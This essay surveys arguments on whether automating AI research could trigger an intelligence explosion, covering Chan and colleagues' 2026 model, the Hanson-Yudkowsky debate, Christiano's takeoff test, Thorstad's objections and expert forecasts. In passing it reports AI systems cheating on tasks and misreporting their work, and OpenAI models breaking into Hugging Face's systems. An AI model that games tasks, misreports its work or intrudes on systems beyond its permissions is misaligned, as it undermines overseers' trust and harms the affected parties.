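Twenty-two researchers published a more careful version of this argument in September 2026. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then produces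 better AI systems. The paper is mainly about software, because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

To estimate the size of the workforce, Chan and colleagues divide the text that a company can generate by the text that a day's research takes. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours:

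$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7}$$

That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ. If the assumed number of tokens per working day is off by a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

The calculation assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models, and that the company uses all of this computing power for research and none for customers. The figure of 500,000 tokens is also questionable, because it measures how much the models wrote in a working day, not how much they would need to write to match a top researcher's daily output. If a day of top-level research took 50 million tokens, the workforce would be 200,000, still far more people than any AI company employs.

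The workforce would then grow as the software became more efficient. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. At those rates, the same budget would pay for 100 times as many AI researchers after between 8 months and 2.1 years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The AI workforce would grow more slowly if the hardware stayed the same, because part of the fall in cost comes from better chips.

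Doubling the number of researchers won't double the speed of research, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some problems have to be solved in order. Chan and colleagues argue that numbers still matter, since AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That seems right, but a twenty-millionth researcher might have nothing useful to do, even though losing nine in ten of today's researchers would stop important projects.

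### How much AI research AI already does

The copying argument starts from automated AI research, so it matters how close companies are to automating it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

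The second figure is more relevant, but it does not mean that Anthropic has automated a quarter of its research. In *Hinton发了首篇RSI论文*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, 梦瑶 (2026) reports that Anthropic stressed Claude did not work entirely unsupervised in any of the measured categories. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

According to Patel, the tenth of OpenAI researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This shows how useful they expect the agents to be, but not how much more research the researchers produce. Direct measurements of output are rarer, but Cotra (2026) draws on METR's investigation of Anthropic to argue in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI has already greatly sped up progress there.

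CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes two interpretations of such changes. Some observers see the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others compare AI to programming languages, which spared people from writing machine code. The comparison is a reason to be cautious about the 80% figure, since compilers have long produced nearly all machine code without causing an explosion. It applies less well when AI chooses the next experiment. One automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference.

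AI systems also have clear gaps. They sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. These debugging failures are a problem for the analogy with mathematics, because Patel describes GPT-6 as able to solve Millennium Prize problems. Evidently, a system can be exceptionally good at proofs and still be unable to work out why an experiment went wrong.

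Chan and colleagues expect these gaps to shrink quickly. In 2023, the best AI systems could complete research tasks that take experts seconds. They can now complete tasks that take experts hours to days, and since 2024 the length of the tasks they can complete has doubled about every three months. Seven more doublings would take 21 months and turn a one-day task into one of 128 working days. On this basis, Chan and colleagues tentatively expect AI to handle months-long research projects by mid-2028. However, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark scores may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over.

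In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Pachocki has predicted a fully automated research system by 2028, according to Lermen (2026), who reminds readers that such forecasts come from people at commercial laboratories. Both men are among the 22 authors, though all wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026).

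### From a year to five weeks

Chan and colleagues then estimate how much faster progress could become after full automation. Their model tracks *A*, the quality of AI software, and assumes that the effective number of AI researchers is proportional to *A*. The growth rate of *A* then depends on *A* itself:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}, \qquad \lambda = 1.40,\quad \beta = 1.01$$

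Here *λ* measures how much extra researchers speed up the work, and *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The values are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. Because *λ* exceeds *β* by 0.39, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace.

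| Doublings completed | Months since full automation | Pace compared with today | Time for one year of today's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1× | 52 weeks |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.25× | 23 weeks |
| 6 | 15 | 5.1× | 10 weeks |
| 9 | 17 | 11× | 4.6 weeks |

Progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 8.5 doublings, a little under a year and a half after full automation. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The model is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, with no immediate boost from the millions of new researchers.

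In other respects it is optimistic. It leaves out limits on compute and data, and it requires returns to research to stay above the break-even level. *λ* also looks high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although the paper says that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Halving both *λ* and *β* would keep their ratio the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. Software would also have to become over 100,000 times better along the way, instead of about 360 times, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. So the five-week figure is best read as an illustration of what the feedback loop could do.

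### What could hold it back

Chan and colleagues concede that several frictions could slow or stop the process, starting with the diminishing returns that their model already includes.

It is less clear whether limited compute would prevent an explosion. Researchers need compute to test their ideas by training models. The limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it still could if small experiments are informative enough. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models and may get better at it, but say that only more data can settle the question.

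Training data could also run short, because the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check them, and the same may work for AI research. In biology, progress might still wait on slow and expensive laboratory work. An explosion could therefore begin in AI research and take much longer to reach other sciences.

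Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and the people doing them would then limit the pace of everything else. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes this problem, but they know of no good data on which tasks will remain or how much they would matter.

Perhaps the most concrete obstacle is that training runs can take three months or more. If progress were ten times faster than it is today, a three-month run would span what is now two and a half years of progress. Companies could get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

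Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI are still too small to trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching the necessary level. People who know these arguments well still disagree about the odds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

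## The case that change will be fast but continuous

In Chan and colleagues' model, AI progress becomes ten times as fast as today without a sudden jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* warns that people often confuse discontinuous progress with very fast continuous progress. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the continuous kind to Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point on its face is hardly higher than the points a millimetre away. The same post reports Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

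### Whether one system could pull far ahead

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about how suddenly AI would advance. Their posts later became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself so quickly, perhaps within weeks or even hours, that it would overpower everyone else. They called this "foom". Hanson expected the gains to come from many contributors and to spread among them.

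Hanson's main reason was that economies grow through many small innovations, very few of which give their inventor a lasting lead. He thought AI would be similar, because an intelligent system depends mostly on a large stock of knowledge and specialised methods, not on a few deep insights. No single team can produce all this quickly, so teams that buy, copy and share each other's work should outpace one that works alone.

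He also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped that better tools would help his team build even better ones. This was a real feedback loop, but the team never got far ahead of the rest of the world, and other people adopted its inventions. Farming and industry each sped up economic growth enormously, but no single village or factory took over the world.

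Hanson still thought change could be fast, with the world economy doubling in weeks or months if the next such transition resembled the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve its own ability to make further improvements. He also doubted that AI systems with different designs could easily share what they had learned.

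Hanson was right that ideas would spread. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-3 on it. Language models also depend on knowledge that millions of people wrote down. But a few general methods were enough to absorb that knowledge, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. And only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs.

Continuous progress could also leave one company far ahead. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at today's pace. Rivals might still keep up if ideas spread faster too, but that might not happen if companies stop publishing and keep their best models to themselves.

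### Christiano's argument from slightly worse systems

Paul Christiano argued for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) without relying on Hanson's view of what intelligence is made of. A slightly worse version of any technology is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first. If a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect, people will already be using it by the time the better one arrives. An AI that transforms the economy over several years should therefore come before one that could do so in a year.

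Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, and expects an AI that improves itself very quickly to come after one that does so more slowly. A company might instead make a leap by training a much larger model than anyone had before, but he expects someone to have trained a medium-sized one first. If one company skips the middle step, another may fill the gap. OpenAI went straight from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but Google released T5, a model of intermediate size.

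Christiano made the disagreement testable by defining a slow takeoff in terms of how long the world economy takes to double. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the current rate) | 2.8% |
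| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A "slow" takeoff therefore includes a period when the world economy grows almost seven times as fast as it does now, possibly followed soon after by a year in which it doubles. AI also changes the world earlier in a slow takeoff, because the weaker systems that precede superintelligence matter too. On Christiano's view, the last year before superintelligence would already be extraordinary, whereas someone who expects a fast takeoff can picture that year as fairly normal.

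AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, applied a general version of the test to history. It looked for times when world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one such doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though economic estimates for those periods are very rough. Every speed-up since then, including the Industrial Revolution, has been gradual enough to pass the test.

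Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about the same chance to superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He added that there was "very little chance" of a transition that looked smooth.

That forecast fits badly with his earlier prediction. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so if superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test, even if each model had been only slightly better than the last.

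Output may also be a poor measure of what AI can do. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable guess. At that rate output would take 14 to 18 years to double, so the test would remain unresolved for a long time, however abruptly AI itself improved.

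### How often technologies have leapt

Christiano's argument relies on the claim that powerful technologies usually have slightly worse predecessors. AI Impacts spent several years checking how often this pattern fails. Its page on discontinuous progress around human-level AI defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above the level expected from past progress. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. If a speed record had been rising by 1 km/h a year and a new machine beat it by 150 km/h, that would be a discontinuity of 150 years.

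*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, across 37 technological trends, ten events clearly added more than a century of progress at once, and another five added between ten and a hundred years.

Some of the ten depended on a new physical principle or material. The most extreme case is nuclear weapons, an advance equal to about 6,000 years of earlier progress in explosives, according to *Discover* magazine. Others include a 1980s superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones, and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, which replaced letters carried by ship.

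A second group consists of projects far bigger than anything before them, such as the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge. These leaps probably had more to do with someone's willingness to pay than with a sudden advance in engineering. Several inventions that changed the world, including penicillin, did not count as discontinuities on the measures AI Impacts used.

Large leaps are therefore possible but rare, and probably even rarer than these figures suggest, because the researchers looked where leaps seemed most likely. They started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. AI Impacts warns that the investigation does not rigorously estimate how often discontinuities happen in general. It calls the base rate for all technologies extremely low and has seen no argument that persuades it to expect large leaps more often in AI.

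But this base rate is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the size of a leap is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a new model would have to score 150 points above the trend to count as even a ten-year discontinuity. A model 40 points above the trend would count as less than three years, and AI Impacts would leave it out of both groups, even though 40 points is considerably more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The historical record is good evidence against a leap worth a century of AI progress, but it provides little evidence about a leap worth three years, which could be enough to catch everyone unprepared.

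### What believers in a leap can reply

Some technologies do nothing useful until they are complete, so a slightly worse version is worth very little. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to his argument. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky used the related example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each layer made only a small difference until each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one further fission. The reaction then grew by itself. AI research might likewise improve steadily for years and then cross the point where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size.

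This is probably the best reply, because it accepts that the inputs grow smoothly and explains why the result might not. However, crossing such a threshold does not by itself cause a leap. If each round of improvements makes possible a further round 0.9 times as large, the gains die out after adding up to ten times the first one. If the factor is 1.1, they never die out, but the gain ten rounds later (two and a half years, if each round takes three months) is still only 2.6 times the first. If the factor is 2, the gain ten rounds later is 1,024 times the first.

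So the outcome depends on how quickly the factor rises once it passes 1, and on how long each round takes. If the abilities that matter for research improve gradually, the factor should rise gradually too, and people would have some time to notice. But if a single missing ability had been holding back everything else, its sudden arrival could make the factor rise abruptly and turn a continuous takeoff into a discontinuous one.

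*Foom & Doom 1* makes a different case for a leap, arguing that superintelligence will come from a new, brain-like kind of AI rather than from larger language models. It estimates that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. If a new design replaced language models, their smooth trends would be weak evidence of how suddenly it would improve. Christiano could answer that the new design would also have weaker early versions. But people might not use those versions if existing language models were better, so the design could attract little attention until it overtook them. This possibility is hard to rule out, although language models' recent success in mathematics makes it less likely that superintelligence must wait for a different design.

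### A century in a decade without a feedback loop

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that technology could advance very rapidly even if AI never sets off a self-sustaining loop of software improvements. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. At the time of the paper, the amount of AI research labour that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability took roughly a tenth as much computing power each year, and the computing power available for it grew about 2.5-fold. This had little effect on total research effort because AI's contribution started out tiny. Once AI's contribution matches the human one, the total will grow at close to AI's rate.

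The table uses a much slower rate, with AI's contribution growing fivefold every year. Human effort stays fixed at 1 for simplicity.

| Years before or after AI matches people | AI research effort | Total effort | Growth of the total over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 before | 0.04 | 1.04 | 3% |
| 1 before | 0.2 | 1.2 | 15% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 after | 5 | 6 | 200% |
| 2 after | 25 | 26 | 333% |

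AI improves at the same rate throughout, but anyone who watched only the total would see it take off within about three years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. They allow for discoveries becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and there is no software feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. After a decade it is about ten million times larger, enough for more than 300 years of progress at current rates.

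Research also needs laboratories, experiments and time, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not, and that AI could design much better experiments and replace some with simulations. To be safe, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a large margin.

The margin is less reassuring than it looks, because extra thinking can't make up for every delay. A millionfold increase in research effort may produce a better drug to test, but a three-year trial could still take three years. An average across fields could also reach "a century of progress" while medicine and energy advanced only a little. And the conservative scenario is itself quite optimistic in assuming that AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient every year for a decade without larger training runs. Still, the argument shows that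 someone can consistently reject the intelligence explosion and expect enormous change.

### Whether the distinction matters

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) observes that almost all discussions of AI safety in San Francisco concern whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI development to prevent it. He has become increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion to have about AI safety.

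This doubt has considerable merit, because steady progress already raises many of the same problems. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of dangers includes new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and a takeover by whoever controls the most powerful systems. None of these requires a sudden jump, and some may not require AI that is better than people at everything.

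Faster change does leave people less time to respond, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If governments take two years to negotiate an AI treaty, they have to anticipate two years of progress at today's pace. If progress becomes ten times as fast, they have to anticipate the equivalent of twenty years at today's pace.

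## The case against an intelligence explosion

Hanson and Christiano doubted that AI would leap ahead in one step, but both thought it could transform the world quickly. Other sceptics doubt that the change would be quick. Thorstad makes the most thorough case. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow.

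### Thorstad's first four reasons

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof lies with the hypothesis's defenders. Very few things grow for long at the accelerating rate that the hypothesis requires, so he gives it a low probability from the start. Defenders would need many excellent reasons to raise that probability, and showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough. This standard seems fair for sustained growth over many orders of magnitude, but a tenfold speed-up lasting a year or two needs much less evidence.

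His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad accepts that AI would cope better than people with the amount there is to know, but the easy discoveries would still run out. However, Chan and colleagues' model includes this effect and still produces an explosion, because the number of AI researchers grows faster than the discoveries get harder.

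The third reason is bottlenecks. If a share *f* of some work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for equipment. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 days instead of 100. Even infinitely fast AI could not get it below 10 days, a tenfold speed-up. Thorstad uses the same proportions for an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the steps can be sped up. But with a tenfold speed-up, a year of progress takes five weeks, as in Chan and colleagues' model. A bottleneck of this size would rule out the growth Thorstad argues against and still permit what many people would call an intelligence explosion.

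Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly creates dangerous heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. But this argument doesn't establish where growth will stop, and Thorstad's own example shows how far it can go first. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022.

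### What more computing power has bought

Thorstad's fifth reason for doubting an intelligence explosion is that intelligence grows far more slowly than computing power. If the two grew at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he finds implausible. His main evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which collected decades of records on five tasks.

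| Task | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance that computing power accounts for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Forecasting temperature three days ahead | Error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Finding oil offshore (BP) | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points, after removing the trend over time | 85% | 33 |

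In each case, multiplying the computing power by ten adds a fixed amount to the score. The US weather agency's computing power grew almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Its forecasts improved usefully but not explosively, with the average error in temperatures predicted three days ahead falling from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

Some of these data are thin. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five systems. They planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because their data were sparse or suspicious.

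A more basic problem is that three of the five measures can't grow exponentially. A forecasting error can't fall below zero, and neither a protein score nor a drilling success rate can exceed 100%. Chess and Go ratings have no ceiling, but they are logarithmic. By the standard formula, 242 extra points multiply a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Chess programs used about 100 million times as much computing power in 2019 as in 1957, which at 242 points per tenfold increase would multiply the odds by about 70,000. The odds still grew more slowly than the computing power, as Thorstad says, but they grew exponentially over time.

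Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential gains. One candidate now is the length of the research tasks that AI can complete, which has been doubling steadily, though Ord's doubts about time horizons apply to it too.

The chess record also contains some evidence for an explosion. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion. IBM needed a supercomputer to reach that level a few years later. Better software can therefore make up for much slower hardware, and the usual argument for an explosion is about software. Programs and computers also improved over the same decades, so some of the gains the table attributes to computing power probably came from better programs.

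Thorstad reads the scaling laws for language models in a similar way, since they also predict less than proportional returns. He considers whether emergent abilities could overcome these diminishing returns. He accepts that emergence is real and that a few sharp leaps could in theory lead to superintelligence, but he has seen no argument showing that this is likely.

### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

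Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the first days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Turing's machines, unlike the AI in Chalmers's argument, could not design anything themselves.

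Bostrom gives several reasons to expect that each further gain in intelligence will take little effort. Thorstad finds some of them plausible but too weak. For example, an AI that had read only a little could improve by absorbing the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and has not become superintelligent. He thinks other reasons, such as the possibility that one clever software insight will be enough, restate the hypothesis without adding evidence.

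The most technical dispute is over recalcitrance, the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Recalcitrance would then halve with each doubling, which his route to hyperbolic growth requires. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because chipmakers needed about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep Moore's law going.

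By itself, this correction does little to weaken Bostrom's argument. Doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over that period. The effort per doubling rose 18-fold, but the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance fell almost as fast as Bostrom assumed. If each doubling adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, recalcitrance rose 18-fold and there is no explosion. Thorstad's answer to Bostrom therefore depends mostly on his fifth reason and on which scale is right for measuring intelligence.

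### The case for a shorter burst

Some philosophers accept much of this criticism and defend a smaller claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but argues that AI systems that help improve AI could still change enough, quickly enough, to matter for safety.

In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson similarly distinguish weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying as the strong one and much easier to defend. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* helps to explain why a limited burst would be dangerous. Such a burst could speed up AI's abilities more than safety research or public understanding, and bigger improvements between releases would leave less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful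 systems.

The smaller claim avoids several of Thorstad's objections. He acknowledges that diminishing returns have less time to accumulate over a few rounds of improvement than over many. A burst also doesn't require intelligence to rise in proportion to computing power, because a company could run more copies of the same model.

In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a commenter objected that identical copies are a poor substitute for different people, because a company staffed entirely by copies of one brilliant engineer would have all her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies could retrain and work on separate problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept less and less able people. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on how many copies the company runs.

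Thorstad reasonably argues that if AI advances more slowly and gains less power, governments and rival companies will have longer to react, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe must explain in more detail how AI could cause one.

### Intelligence as part of a culture

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence cannot be raised in isolation, because a mind develops together with a body, an environment and a culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges. If brainpower were the main limit on what people can achieve, Chollet reasoned, those with extremely high IQs would be taking over the world. He thought that civilisation as a whole would produce superhuman AI, and that no such AI could then build a better one by itself.

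Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that human brains differ very little compared with how much minds could differ, so we can learn little about the limits of AI from the careers of clever people. He also argued that although any mind needs some experience of the world, that doesn't mean it needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed centuries of human play in three days.

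Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, was annoyed to see this trivial result used to draw conclusions about AI. Most possible problems have no pattern, but the real world is full of patterns. For example, a rule that predicts coin flips from past flips does no better than chance when averaged over all possible sequences, but it soon does well with a biased coin.

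Nine years later, Chollet looks right about where intelligence comes from but wrong about how much that would slow AI down. Language models got most of their abilities from human culture, as he might have predicted, but they absorbed it in weeks or months of training, without a childhood or a body. He described the AI of 2017 as specialised in extremely narrow tasks. Today's models write software and hold conversations, and they have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. His remark that mathematics was advancing little faster than in 1920 also looks less convincing now.

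Chollet's point about bottlenecks has held up better. He observed that feedback loops are everywhere, as in investing, where returns are reinvested to earn more, but that other parts of the system usually hold them back. *When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding, 2020) quotes the writer Ramez Naam's example of Intel. Its engineers used computers to design faster chips, which made the next generation of design computers faster, and the result was decades of growth without an explosion.

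Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops run at very different speeds, and that the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon is also a feedback loop. Intel's loop also depended on hundreds of engineers for each chip, who, like Engelbart's team, thought no faster when their tools improved. If people do half the work, faster machines can at most double the pace. Intel is therefore good evidence about AI research while people still do much of it, but weaker evidence about research done entirely by AI.

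### Self-improvement with people in the loop

Nobody has yet observed full automation of this kind. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) points out that no AI system has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. Even when models learn by competing against themselves, people decide what counts as success and which changes the system may try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes AI that helps with research from a reliable process in which AI generates, tests and adopts its own improvements with little human direction.

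The events of 2026 do not refute this objection. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development work in August, but people still supervised it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* also found no acceleration in the decline of pretraining loss that would indicate self-improvement. OpenAI's loss has since begun to fall much faster, though not necessarily because of self-improvement. The lack of an explosion so far is weak evidence against one, because people who predict one expect it only after AI takes over most of the research.

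There is also a technical reason to doubt that AI could improve entirely by itself. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model which learns only from its own output will degenerate. Suppose a model mentions a certain rare fact in one of every 1,000 texts on average, and writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor cannot learn it. Over many generations, more and more facts would disappear. According to the paper, systems with an outside source of information behave differently. AI research has several such sources, since code either runs or fails and researchers can test predictions against human writing. The result therefore limits an AI that learns only from itself much more than it limits AIs doing research in a laboratory.

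### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades even if its abilities improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing new AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people and institutions to use them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to reorganise buildings and production around it. Hospitals and courts can't safely hand important decisions to a new system as soon as it is released.

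*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that people who expect society to become unrecognisable very quickly are implicitly talking about the entire economy improving itself. Fully automating the economy, including its physical parts, would take much longer than improving a model.

This argument is persuasive for the economy as a whole, and it fits Moll and Imas's doubts about growth above 10%. It is much less convincing for AI research, because the companies that build the models can use them immediately, without waiting for customers or regulators, as Anthropic did when it let AI write most of its code. Slow adoption elsewhere could still limit the loop indirectly, for instance if companies earned too little from AI to pay for more chips. But some harms don't depend on adoption. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, though the company had not chosen to use those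 models.

### What a panel of experts expects

Many experts also expect progress to be slower than the AI companies do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of prediction. It asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in which year they expect this if it happens. To count, a commercially available system must meet two conditions:

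- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, someone with the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%.

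The question did not ask about an intelligence explosion, but the answers suggest that most of the panel does not expect one soon. AI could automate AI research while still being mediocre at legal work, but anyone confident of an explosion by 2028 would presumably expect AI to master the other professions long before 2050. The panel does not rule out enormous change, though. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to agriculture's, and a further 11% chance that it will be comparable to that of the rise of humans.

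The panel's record suggests that it may underestimate the speed of AI progress. It predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

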